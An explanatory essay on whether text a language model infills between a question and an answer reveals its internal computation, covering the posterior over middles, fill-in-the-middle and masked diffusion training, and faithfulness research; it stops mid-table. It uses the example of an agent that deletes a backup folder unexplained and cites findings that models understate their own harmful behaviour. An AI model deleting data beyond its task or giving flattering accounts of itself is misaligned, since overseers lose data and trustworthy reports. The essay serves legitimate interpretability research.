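# Using infilled completions to probe intermediate computation in language models

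## What an infilled completion is and what it might reveal

An infilled completion is text that a language model writes to fill a gap, given the text before it (the prefix) and the text after it (the suffix). The missing part is called the middle. In code editors, models use infilling to write the lines that join the code above the cursor to the code below it. Researchers have also applied it to reasoning, by giving a model a question as the prefix and an answer as the suffix and asking for the steps that would lead from one to the other. The model usually writes something readable, but it is harder to determine how much that text reveals about the way a model reached its answer.

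Language models take in sequences of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and output new tokens one at a time (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). A left-to-right model, the most common kind, predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Each prediction takes one forward pass, in which the network processes the text so far, layer by layer, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Attention layers move information between token positions, and other layers process the information at each position. The numbers these layers compute along the way are the model's activations. Software then picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. The reader sees the tokens but not the activations, which someone has to record separately.

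In chain of thought, a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, which lets it spend many forward passes on a question. Each token of reasoning takes one pass, and later passes can use the tokens already written. Current reasoning models keep this text separate from the answer. For example, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes model outputs as a reasoning trace between two markers, followed by the final answer. A direct answer has no written reasoning before it, so if the answer is a single token, the model has to compute it in the forward pass over the question.

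*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference between explicit and implicit reasoning in symbols. Write x for the question, a for the answer and π for the model's probabilities. In explicit reasoning, the model first generates written steps y and then samples the answer from π(a | x, y). In implicit reasoning, a series of internal states h replaces y, and the model outputs only a. This parallel is convenient but a little misleading, because the written steps are separate sentences, while the internal states are large arrays of numbers that may not divide into steps a sentence could describe. Infilling generates a y from x and a, and it is tempting to read that y as a translation of h.

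People have practical reasons to want the missing steps. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that runs commands on a computer, is told to free up disk space, and the next line of its log deletes a folder of backups. The log contains no reason for the deletion, and whoever decides whether to run the agent again would want one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, explains that knowing how models reach their outputs would help people check that the models do what their makers intend. It also notes that a chain of thought may give the actual steps or may be a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion. This doubt is greater for an infilled middle, because the model is given the conclusion before it writes the argument.

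### Two small questions

Two prompts from Lindsey and colleagues make the difficulty concrete. One reads "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completes it with "Austin". The obvious middle is:

- "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin."

The wording can vary, but it is hard to think of a middle that explains the answer and doesn't include Texas as a step. The only real alternative is that the model met a similar sentence in training and memorised how it ends, in which case the accurate middle is blank. Lindsey and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

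The other prompt is a sum, 36 + 59, with the answer 95. Here there are several routes, a route being a particular sequence of intermediate steps from question to answer:

- "6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. So 95."
- "30 + 50 = 80. 6 + 9 = 15. 80 + 15 = 95."
- "59 is one less than 60. 36 + 60 = 96, and 96 − 1 = 95."
- "59 + 30 = 89. 89 + 6 = 95."
- "The addition table has 95 for 36 + 59."

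Anthropic names the memorised table and the longhand method from school as two things a reader might suspect. The other three are ways people add. All five reach 95 without error, so the suffix doesn't rule out any of them.

The two questions are poor tests for different reasons. A middle that mentions Texas is weak evidence because almost anyone filling that gap would mention Texas, whatever the model did. The middle that carries the 1 is more specific, but so far we have no reason to prefer it to the other four.

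### What a middle may stand for

Someone who presents the carrying text as the missing middle could mean that it would plausibly fit the gap, that the model would have written it if asked to reason before answering, or that it describes what the model computed in its activations when it produced "95". Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, so the last doesn't imply the other two.

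Infilling systems aim to produce text that plausibly fits its context. *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks* (Donahue, Lee and Liang, 2020) defines the task as predicting missing spans that are consistent with the text on both sides, and notes that many fillings may be reasonable. A Stanford AI Lab post about the same work gives the example "She ate ____ for ____". The blanks can be filled with "leftover pasta" and "lunch", or with "rather quickly" and "she was in a hurry that evening", where "for" means "because". A more recent test, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), asks models for the "most plausible missing part" of a story and has another model grade how well the text fills the gap. A high grade shows that the text fits the story, but not how the model computed it.

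The same applies to the sum. A model might retrieve 95 from memory but write out the carrying method whenever someone asks it to reason. A middle that goes through 96 − 1 would fit the gap perfectly, but it would describe neither how the model got the answer nor what the model would write.

*Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the text a model fills in to fit a given answer differs from what it writes without that answer. The paper uses masked diffusion language models, which learn to predict randomly masked tokens from all the visible tokens on both sides. In the problem, Ms. Warren runs at 6 mph for 20 minutes and then walks at 2 mph for 30 minutes. Without the answer, LLaDA-8B-Instruct wrote 2 miles for the run and 2 miles for the walk, and answered 4. With the correct answer already in place, the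 same model filled in 1 mile for the walk and a total of 3.

Without the supplied suffix, the model would therefore have written the reasoning with the mistake, which neither leads to 3 nor fits a suffix of 3. The infilled reasoning fits that suffix, but it is not what the model wrote unaided. It also can't describe how the model computed the 3, because the researchers supplied that number. A middle can describe the computation behind a suffix only if the model produced that suffix.

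The remaining case, a computation that matches no text the model would write, is harder to demonstrate, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) comes close. It studies models that output only filler, such as a row of ten dots, before they answer. The experimenters used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to intermediate activations to read them as tokens, and found intermediate values of the calculation at the dot positions. They compared filler with chain of thought on systems of equations. When the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in the lens output directly before the position where the model wrote it. With filler, the pattern looked more like the model's ordinary single-pass computation, spread over the available positions, than like a written derivation.

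The values were present while the text in the gap was dots, though being able to read a value doesn't prove that the model used it. Someone could list what the logit lens picks up at each position and use that list as the middle. The list might fairly describe part of the computation, but it would look odd as text, and there is no reason to expect the model to write it when asked to reason.

Sometimes all three claims will be true of the same middle. "Dallas is in Texas" could well be plausible, what the model would write, and what it computed. But the words would be the same if only the first claim were true, which matters a good deal for the agent that deleted the backups. "These backups are more than a year old and copies exist elsewhere" is a sensible middle, but it would be just as sensible if the agent had picked the folder only because it was the largest.

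### A short history of text infilling

Researchers in psychology and education have used the cloze task, in which people fill in single words removed from a passage, since 1953. In 2020 Donahue and colleagues extended the idea to spans of unknown length. They trained GPT-2, a left-to-right model, on texts with blanks and put the missing words at the end, so that the model could use the text on both sides of a blank when filling it. On short stories, the model's perplexity on a missing sentence (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, so lower is better) was 15.6, compared with 18.3 for a model given only the text before the gap and 27.1 for one given only the text after. In a story about a hostess preparing for guests, the model wrote that her friends wanted pizza, where the human author had written that the place looked spotless. Human judges asked to identify the machine's sentence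 in five-sentence stories failed 45% of the time.

The technique reached products in 2022, when OpenAI added an insert feature to GPT-3 and to Codex, its model for code. The original motive was code, since programmers mostly add lines to the middle of existing files. Later that year, *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022) described some of the research behind the feature. Fill-in-the-middle (FIM) training takes some of the training documents and moves the middle of each to its end, without changing the model's architecture. It did not measurably harm ordinary left-to-right generation in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

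Infilling proved hard because it is easier to continue a text plausibly than to continue it towards a fixed ending. Bavarian and colleagues give the example of a text that opens with a child who only likes video games and has to end with how the narrator first got interested in AI research. One sample describes thirteen-hour days and skipped classes and never reaches the ending. Another connects the two parts well by giving the child an interest in building bots that play the games, a detail that is there because the text had to lead to AI research.

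By 2025 researchers were using models to fill gaps in reasoning. *From Few to Many* (2025) uses the word "infilling" for a prompt that gives a question and its correct answer and asks for the steps that lead to it. In *MathFimer*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed a random step from worked mathematics solutions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to restore it. They then ran the model between every pair of neighbouring steps in existing datasets to make the solutions more detailed. When a solution was already detailed enough, the model still inserted text, which tended to be very close to the next step, so Yan and colleagues had to discard insertions that were too similar to it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also looks for missing steps in solutions, but its prompt allows the reply "No missing steps". A reader would want that reply if a model has simply memorised that the Dallas sentence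 ends in Austin.

In October 2025, Horvitz and colleagues applied masked diffusion models to the same task. They fixed the answer and let the model fill in the reasoning. Training on the results raised the accuracy of LLaDA-8B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 14.9%, compared with 13.4% for training on human-written reasoning. Masked diffusion models have since grown, and *From Interface to Inference* (2026) describes models with 7 billion to 100 billion parameters, as well as industrial systems. Left-to-right models can also be trained to infill. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) trains one to repair faulty reasoning by filling in the steps between a verified premise and a verified later milestone. It reports better accuracy and 31.2% fewer tokens than the best competing method.

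These projects aimed to produce better training data, or more accurate answers with less compute, and they measured success by those goals. An infilled step can do well on all those measures even if no model ever computed it. MathFimer inserted steps into solutions from existing datasets, so it had no hidden computation of its own to recover.

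## Deciding what the completion is meant to show

Suppose a model answers 36 + 59 directly, then later fills in the text between the question and the answer, and that text carries the 1. Whether the model also carried the 1 when it answered depends on several things. The only part of the problem with an exact answer is how probable each possible infill is, given the text before and after it.

### The posterior over middles

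Write x for the prefix, z for the middle and y for the suffix. (The earlier notation for explicit reasoning used y for the written steps. From here on it is the ending.) A left-to-right model assigns a probability to every text, so Bayes' rule gives a probability for every middle between two fixed ends:

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) p(y | x, z) / Σ_z′ p(z′ | x) p(y | x, z′)

This is the posterior over middles. The prior, p(z | x), is the probability that the model writes z after the prefix when it isn't given the suffix. The likelihood, p(y | x, z), is the probability that it writes the suffix after the prefix and z. Their product is the probability of writing z and then y after the prefix. The denominator sums that product over every possible middle z′, which gives the total probability of writing some middle and then the suffix. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

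*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) gives a small example with the prefix "The cat was hungry" and the suffix "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". The middle "She ate a mouse" fits both, since a hungry cat may well eat a mouse and a fed cat may well be sleepy. "She found nothing to eat" might be fairly likely after the prefix, but it makes the suffix unlikely.

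The likelihood is simple if the middle always ends by stating an answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman et al., 2023) sets it to 1 when the written reasoning reaches the given answer and to 0 otherwise. You then get the posterior by removing every text that misses the answer and scaling up the rest by the same factor, so any two texts that reach 95 keep the relative odds they had before the answer was given.

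Every term in the formula is the probability that a model writes some text, and none refers to activations. To get from "the infill says z" to "the model computed z", someone has to add four premises:

1. The sampler draws from the posterior.
2. The infilling model is the one that produced the suffix.
3. The routes a model writes mirror those it takes when it writes nothing.
4. The suffix tells the candidate routes apart.

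If one of them fails, the middle might still be right, but the infilling would no longer be evidence that it is.

### Whether the sampler draws from the posterior

A language model can easily score a finished text by running over the prefix, middle and suffix together. Sampling a middle with the right probabilities is much harder. Hu and colleagues call this intractable, because the correct probability for the middle's first token depends on a sum over all the ways the text could continue from that token to the suffix. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't include that sum.

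The usual shortcut is to show the model the answer and ask for the reasoning, but the resulting samples needn't come from the posterior. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that reasoning generated with the answer visible has a different distribution from the reasoning a model has to produce at inference time, without the answer. Some difference is expected, since the posterior also differs from the prior whenever the answer carries information. It is a problem when the model writes middles that it would hardly ever have written when reaching that answer without seeing it.

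Phan and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a second model, a guide, to propose reasoning given the answer. In some runs the reasoning shrank to nothing. After careful tuning the guide stopped producing empty reasoning, but it learned to imitate ordinary reasoning until the end and then insert the correct answer, whether or not the reasoning supported it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, describe a similar risk, in which answer tokens leak into the reasoning. They trained their sampler on reasoning that the model had written without seeing the answer, giving more weight to reasoning that tended to lead to correct answers.

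For the sum, a pasted middle might read "6 + 9 = 15, write 5. 3 + 5 = 8. So 95." This text should have very low probability under the true posterior, because a model that has just written "3 + 5 = 8" seldom goes on to write "95", but a prompted sampler could still produce the text often.

This premise is the easiest of the four to repair. A researcher can let the model reason without seeing the answer and keep only the texts that reach it, which is quick unless the model rarely reaches that answer. The researcher can also correct for the sampler's bias in other ways.

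### Choosing which model fills the gap

If a second model fills the gap, the formula still holds, but it uses the second model's probabilities, so the posterior describes how that model would get to 95 in writing. With self-infilling, the model that produced the suffix also writes the middle, so the probabilities come from the right model as long as the weights, instructions and sampling settings haven't changed. Fine-tuning a left-to-right model to fill gaps changes its weights, so it is no longer quite the model that gave the answer.

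It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The closest evidence comes from studies of self-explanation, which test whether a model has privileged access, meaning that it can describe its own workings better than outsiders can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what activations inside Llama-3.1-8B represent. They scored each description by how well it predicted where those activations would be high, with 100 as a perfect correlation. On a kind of activation not included in the training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8 at best and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same series, scored 49.3, so being closely related to the target model seems to have helped about as much as being the target itself.

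In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own explanations have a real but small advantage over other models' explanations for predicting its answers. They asked predictor models to guess how a model would answer a slightly altered question, such as one about a patient of a different age, with and without that model's explanation of its first answer. The model's own explanations gave 30% to 36% of the achievable improvement, depending on the model family. Explanations from models of other families that had given the same first answer gave 28% to 33%. The model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the other models' explanations gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

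Other results are less favourable. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour in nine evaluations, but other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, with no extra advantage in predicting themselves. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but does not take this as proof of introspection.

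None of these studies used infilling, and I think their negative results are weaker evidence against self-infilling than against self-explanation. Samples from a model's own posterior depend on its probabilities and don't require it to have any insight into itself. The difference shrinks when the "infilling" is done with a prompt that reveals the answer and asks how one gets there, since that is almost a request for an explanation.

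So a claim about a particular model calls for self-infilling, and another model is useful as a control. If an unrelated model writes the same middle just as often, the text may reflect common knowledge about how people add. The control matters even more for the agent that deleted the backups. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that models understate harmful behaviour when asked about themselves, compared with when asked the same question about a generic agent. The agent is therefore likely to give a flattering reason for the deletion whether or not it is true, and testing a second model could show how easily that reason comes up anyway.

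### Whether written and silent routes match

If the model reasoned in writing before it answered, we could read that reasoning and would have little need for an infill. Infills are more interesting when the model answered directly, but then the formula describes something that didn't happen. Its denominator is the probability of the answer summed over all written reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues distinguish from the probability that the model gives the answer without thinking. The two probabilities can differ. The posterior describes how the model would have reached 95 in writing, although the model actually produced 95 in a forward pass without writing any reasoning.

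The best argument for treating the two alike is that the same network produces both. Whatever a model has learned about Texas, or about carrying, is in one set of weights, which it uses whether or not it writes the steps. The training data also mixes worked solutions with bare results, so a method learned from the solutions could help the model produce the results. The two therefore probably have something in common.

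For recalling facts, there is evidence that written and silent answers have something in common. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts asking for the capital of the country containing a given city. The model never wrote the country. Shalev Merin then used activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another run to see whether the output changes. Replacing only the part that encoded the country changed the answer to match in 79 percentage points more of the pairs than replacing a random part did. A written answer would very likely name the country, and the silent one used it too. This makes "Dallas is in Texas" a more credible middle than it seemed, although the experiment used a different model and different places.

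Shalev Merin got a different result for arithmetic. The problems had two steps, such as b = 2 + 3 followed by a = 1 + b. When the model wrote out b and then a, changing the part of the activations that held the written b changed a in 81% of pairs. When the model correctly answered directly, he replaced the whole state at all five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer, at every layer. If the model had been carrying b forward, the answer should have changed to fit the new b. It did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when he replaced the state at one of the numbers in the question. The model therefore doesn't seem to carry b forward as a separate result, though he doesn't rule out that it weakly carries b in combination with another number, or the final answer itself. An infilled middle that reads "b = 5, so a = 6" would be correct and typical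 of what the model writes, but it would poorly describe how the model reached its direct answer.

There are also general reasons for doubt. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that standard training scores each output separately, so a model can get the maximum score for both a worked solution and a bare answer even if the two have no steps in common. They accept that consistency may emerge at scale, given enough data of the right kind, but the objective does not require it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, concludes that writing out steps makes the internal computation more stepwise, with the model using the written tokens as external memory. It also describes several pathways running in parallel. If a direct answer draws on two or three pathways at once, there is no single route for an infilled middle to describe.

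Sometimes a model can't do silently the reasoning it can do in writing. Balesni and Korbak (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models invented facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed when both facts were invented, but they could succeed when one was a natural fact.

Models can often reach the same answer without their written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis and found that at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. These models evidently could reach the same answers without writing out the steps. This also doesn't settle whether they followed the steps in the text internally or used a different method that made the text unnecessary.

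The evidence for this premise is indirect, because these experiments look at steps a model might write, not at infilled completions. The evidence suggests that the premise is reasonable when a model uses one fact to look up another, but doubtful for arithmetic. Anyone who relies on the premise needs to test it on their own task, using the model's behaviour or its activations.

### What the suffix can tell apart

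For the last premise, we can return to 36 + 59 and consider only three routes: carrying, rounding 59 up to 60, and recalling the sum from memory. Here z stands for a group of texts that take the same route, including those with mistakes, and the likelihood is the share of that group that ends in the given answer. The priors and likelihoods in the table are invented, and the posteriors are calculated from them.

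| Route | Prior | Likelihood of 95 | Posterior given 95 | Likelihood of 85 | Posterior given 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Rounding | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Recall | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

For the answer 95, the carrying row works out as 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The other two products are 0.194 and 0.099, so the total is 0.958, and 0.665 / 0.958 is about 0.69. The prior was 0.70, so seeing the answer barely changes the probability, because every route gets this sum right nearly every time. Drawing a thousand middles wouldn't help, since about 690 of them would carry the 1 just because this imaginary model usually writes out sums that way.

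The wrong answer 85 is far more informative. It comes from adding 6 and 9, writing the 5 and forgetting to carry the 1. Rounding hardly ever produces 85, and recall produces it only occasionally. Seeing 85 therefore raises the odds of carrying over rounding from 3.5 to 1 to 105 to 1. An answer of 97 would instead suggest that someone rounded up to 60 and then added the extra 1 rather than subtracting it.

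The problem about Ms. Warren's run and walk has the same structure. Several orderly solutions lead to the correct answer, but the diffusion model answered 4 when unaided, which suggests one particular mistake.

So characteristic errors can identify a written route even when correct answers cannot. To use this method, a researcher would need to replace my invented error rates with real ones, which they could estimate by having the model write out many sums and counting which routes lead to which mistakes. A capable model may get this sum wrong so rarely that the researcher would need harder ones.

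Even then, the 0.97 applies only to texts. Suppose the same model, when it answers directly, recalls the sum with probability 0.7, rounds with 0.2 and carries with 0.1, and makes the same kinds of error at the same rates. The posterior after 85 is then about 0.52 for recall and 0.45 for carrying. Its error rates when answering directly might also be different, or it might compute the sum in a way nobody writes down, which Bayes' rule can't favour because it isn't among the hypotheses. To infer the computation from the mistake, one still has to assume or show that the routes the model uses when answering directly match the written ones.

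### What to record before sampling

An infilled middle usually looks sensible, so it is easy to decide afterwards that it was what one was looking for. It helps to write down four choices before drawing any samples. For the sum, the record might look like this:

- The claim: when this model answers two-digit sums directly, it adds the units first and carries.
- The rival routes: rounding, recall, adding tens and units separately, and some computation that no ordinary text describes.
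- Who infills: the same model with the same weights and settings, plus an unrelated model as a control.
- What would count against the claim: on sums that need a carry, the model's wrong direct answers are exactly ten too low no more often than they are exactly ten too high.

How much of the rest is necessary depends on how the claim is worded. A claim only that a middle fits the gap needs none of the four premises. A claim about what the model would have written doesn't need the premise about silent routes, and it may not need infilling either. When the answer is uninformative, as 95 is, the posterior is nearly the prior, so it is simpler to ask the model to reason without showing it the answer.

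The condition for failure needs a numerical threshold and should allow for an inconclusive result. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested claims that a specific edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved it by at most 15. Shalev Merin's rules for deciding whether a model uses a value include an "unclear" verdict between yes and no, and a test that fails on a case with a known answer can't be scored at all. One of his tests failed this way on a value the model was certainly computing, and he replaced it before applying the method to the open questions. For the sum, the equivalent would be to try the error comparison first on sums the model works out in writing, where you can see whether it carried a digit.

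## Generating the middle with models trained to fill gaps

Sampling from the posterior is hard because an ordinary left-to-right model can't condition on the suffix while it generates the middle. Two kinds of training remove this obstacle. FIM training puts the suffix before the middle, so the model can condition on it when generating the middle. Masked diffusion training teaches a model to predict missing tokens from the tokens on both sides. With either kind of model, a researcher can get an infilled completion by supplying the two ends. But neither kind of training compares these completions with the same model's left-to-right output, so they may not follow the posterior.

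### Moving the suffix ahead of the middle

Bavarian and colleagues prepared their training data like this:

1. Cut a document at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix.
2. Move the middle to the end, after the suffix.
3. Put a special token in front of each piece to mark which one it is, and another after the middle to mark the end.
4. Train the model to predict each next token, as usual.

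They rearranged about half of the documents and left the rest in order. The model learned to predict all three pieces, not just the middle. Preliminary experiments suggested this was crucial for preserving the model's left-to-right ability.

A worked sum shows the two orderings they used:

| Ordering | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original document | 36 + 59 = ? | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. | The answer is 95. |
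| Prefix-suffix-middle | 36 + 59 = ? | The answer is 95. | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. |
| Suffix-prefix-middle | The answer is 95. | 36 + 59 = ? | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. |

The middle comes last in both rearranged versions, so the model can use both the question and the answer when it predicts each token of the middle. To get an infilled completion, a researcher supplies the two known pieces with their markers, and the model generates the middle. The main reason for putting the suffix first is speed. As a programmer types, the prefix grows, but the software can reuse the computation it has already done for the suffix if the suffix comes first. Bavarian and colleagues trained on an even mix of the two orderings and found that suffix-first did slightly better on infilling tests.

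The timing of a model's FIM training matters for self-infilling. If the initial training includes FIM examples, the same weights can both answer the question and fill the gap. Adding FIM later by fine-tuning changes the weights, and Bavarian and colleagues found that it also took a lot of extra compute to reach similar performance.

Unlike ordinary generation, infilling must stop at a point where the suffix can follow, and the model learns to produce an end marker there. If it hasn't produced one within a reasonable number of tokens, it often has difficulty connecting the two ends, and the text tends to be worse. Bavarian and colleagues therefore draw several samples and consider the end marker when choosing among them. This is sensible in a code editor, but it can distort samples meant as evidence. A length limit removes the longest middles, which makes short ones look more common than they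 are.

The model can also produce the end marker immediately and leave the middle empty, which would be accurate if a model had memorised the Dallas sentence. An empty middle is unlikely, though, because FIM training teaches a model what usually lies between two such ends in a document. Documents often have a worked method between "36 + 59" and "95", but they contain no information about how this particular model gets to 95.

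### Filling gaps in worked solutions

Yan and colleagues applied FIM training to documents that consist entirely of reasoning. To train MathFimer, they used NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of 853,000 mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. They picked a random step as the middle three times for each problem, which gave about 2.5 million examples. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these examples in prefix-suffix-middle order, computing the loss only on the middle.

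In one MathFimer example, a shop has 24 apples and oranges in total, with 6 more apples than oranges. The solution uses x for the number of apples and x − 6 for the number of oranges, then immediately gives the equation x + (x − 6) = 24. MathFimer inserted a sentence between these steps explaining that the equation follows from the total being 24. This makes the solution easier to follow, but the model only had to supply a reason for an equation that was already on the next line.

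Every gap in MathFimer's training data had exactly one step missing, so the data included no examples where nothing should be added. This probably explains why the model tends to nearly repeat the next step when a solution is already detailed.

Yan and colleagues tested the expanded solutions by training other models on them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8% on GSM8K after training on MathInstruct-CoT and 75.2% after training on the expanded version. Most of the other comparisons also showed gains, but when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the expanded NuminaMath-CoT, its average over four benchmarks fell from 50.3% to 49.9%. The inserted steps make the solutions longer and also bring in whatever MathFimer learned from its own 853,000 problems, so it is hard to tell whether the added length or that learning helped.

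Teleological Reasoning Infilling (TRI), the system in *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair*, fills larger gaps and checks the result. Its training data is about 780,000 examples from solutions to competition mathematics problems and from formal proofs. Each example has a gap of several steps between two steps that a program could verify independently, using Python for the competition problems and the proof checker Lean 4 for the proofs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B to restore the missing steps. They then had it write several versions of each middle and trained it to prefer those that passed the check over those that failed.

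TRI repairs reasoning that another model, the draft model, has written:

1. The checker finds the first faulty step in the draft.
2. Everything before that step becomes the prefix.
3. The next later step that passes the check on its own becomes the suffix.
4. TRI writes a new middle, and the checker goes over the whole solution again.

On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, TRI reached 53.7%. The best competing method reached 47.3% by having Qwen2.5-72B write 16 solutions and taking the most common answer. TRI's saving in tokens is relative to a single chain of thought from Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 42.1% on those problems.

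When the researchers replaced the checker with GPT-4o as a judge during preference training, accuracy on the hardest problems fell to 46.2%. They attribute the drop to GPT-4o accepting steps that sounded right but didn't follow. Judging infilled completions by reading them is therefore risky, since even deciding whether a middle is valid can be too hard for a capable model that has only the text.

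Like MathFimer, TRI is judged by how useful its text is, not by whether the text matches a model's computation. A match would make its results worse, because TRI is meant to replace a faulty step that the draft model wrote, and an accurate record of that model's reasoning would include the fault.

### Filling masked positions

A masked diffusion model doesn't have to work from left to right. In training, software hides a random set of positions M in a text w, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. The training maximises this quantity:

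E_M [ Σ_{j ∈ M} log p(w_j | visible tokens) ]

The sum is over the log-probabilities the model gives to the correct hidden tokens, and E_M averages over random choices of M. To generate text, the model starts with every output position masked. At each step it produces a probability distribution for every masked position, and the sampler fills in one or more of these positions, usually those where the model is most certain. Many samplers divide the output into blocks, complete the blocks from left to right, and allow any order within each block.

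Horvitz and colleagues used this to infill reasoning. Their template has a stretch of masked positions for the reasoning, then fixed words such as "The answer is", then a few positions for the answer. If both stretches are masked, the model solves the problem. If a researcher fills in the answer, the model generates reasoning to go with it, without an extra prompt or a second model. The template also improved ordinary problem-solving, raising the share of GSM8K test problems that LLaDA-8B-Base solved from 13.9% to 51.2% before any further training.

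With masked diffusion, the researcher has to choose the number of masked positions in advance, although the model can leave some empty by filling them with end-of-text tokens. Newer diffusion models can delete positions during generation. One of these, DreamOn, solved 60.6% of GSM8K problems with a fixed length and 66.4% when it could delete positions, using the template both times. The space available can therefore affect the reasoning, so researchers should try more than one length before concluding that a model tends to take a particular route.

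### Correct reasoning for problems the model failed

Horvitz and colleagues tested the method on the 1,419 of 7,473 GSM8K training problems that LLaDA-8B-Instruct had answered incorrectly. For each problem, they filled in the correct answer and had both LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-8B-Base, the version without instruction training, write the reasoning. They then had the reasoning judged by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which specialises in scoring steps of mathematical solutions, and by GPT-4o, which they instructed to grade strictly. The table shows the share of the reasoning that each judge rated correct.

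| Model that wrote the reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 0.31 | 0.36 |

So having the answer was enough to produce acceptable reasoning for roughly 40% of the problems the instruct model had failed. The judges are also models, and TRI's experience with GPT-4o suggests treating the exact figures with some caution.

Writing the answer into its place at the end also worked better than giving it as a hint in the prompt. On 1,000 of the failed problems, GPT-4o accepted 44.1% of the instruct model's infilled reasoning, compared with 37.0% of the reasoning it wrote after a hint. For the base model, the figures were 33.9% and 13.5%. The base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it may not be able to use a hint well, but it was trained to fill masked positions.

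In most cases, though, the infilled reasoning was still wrong, and sometimes it didn't lead to the answer. In one problem, Tommy needs 48 pounds of flour and can buy 10-pound bags for $10 each. He needs five bags, so the answer is $50. With 50 already in place, LLaDA wrote that 48/10 is 4 bags, which cost $40. A sampler that followed the posterior should seldom produce reasoning that arrives at 40 when the next line gives 50.

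Researchers can catch some of these failures without an outside judge. Horvitz and colleagues revealed each infilled text to LLaDA a little at a time and recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct answer along the way. Reasoning that GPT-4o had accepted tended to score higher on this measure. A randomly chosen accepted text outscored a randomly chosen rejected one about 74% of the time. A low score is a reason to suspect that the middle doesn't support the suffix.

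The researchers also used infilled reasoning as training data. They gave LLaDA-8B-Base the correct answers to all 7,473 training problems, had it fill in the reasoning, and then trained it on the result. Its accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 51.2% to 66.1%, while training on the human-written solutions raised it to 64.6%. I wouldn't make much of the difference, because about 12% of the human solutions were too long and lost their beginnings. The infilled training set covered every problem, so it probably included hundreds of incorrect solutions. Reasoning evidently doesn't have to be correct to be useful for training, let alone be a faithful account of what a model computed.

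The correct reasoning infilled for the 1,419 problems can't be a record of the failed attempts, because those attempts led to different answers. The infilled reasoning and the failed attempt can share some steps. In the problem about Ms. Warren, for example, both have her running 2 miles. But the infilled version doesn't contain the mistake about the walk, which is what someone investigating the failure would want to find.

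For that purpose, a researcher would have to supply the model's own answer, 4, and check whether the infilled reasoning makes the same mistake. This would be a fair test of the method because the original reasoning is written down. Horvitz and colleagues had no reason to run it, since they wanted good training data. Their correct infills might still be reasoning the model could have written, because they counted a problem as failed after a single attempt with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Other attempts might have produced correct reasoning.

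### Why the infill may not be the posterior

Horvitz and colleagues describe filling in the answer as sampling directly from the model's posterior over reasoning. This is true only if the probabilities the model gives for different gaps are consistent with each other, and training doesn't guarantee this.

A text of two tokens is enough to show the problem. Suppose a prompt reads "I worked out 36 + 59 by", and the model adds one token for the method, "carrying" or "rounding", and one for the answer, "95" or "85". There are four possible texts, and their probabilities add up to 1, so three numbers determine all of them. But a model that can fill any gap supplies six numbers. The ones in this table are invented:

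| Token to predict | Visible token | Model's output | Value implied by the first three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
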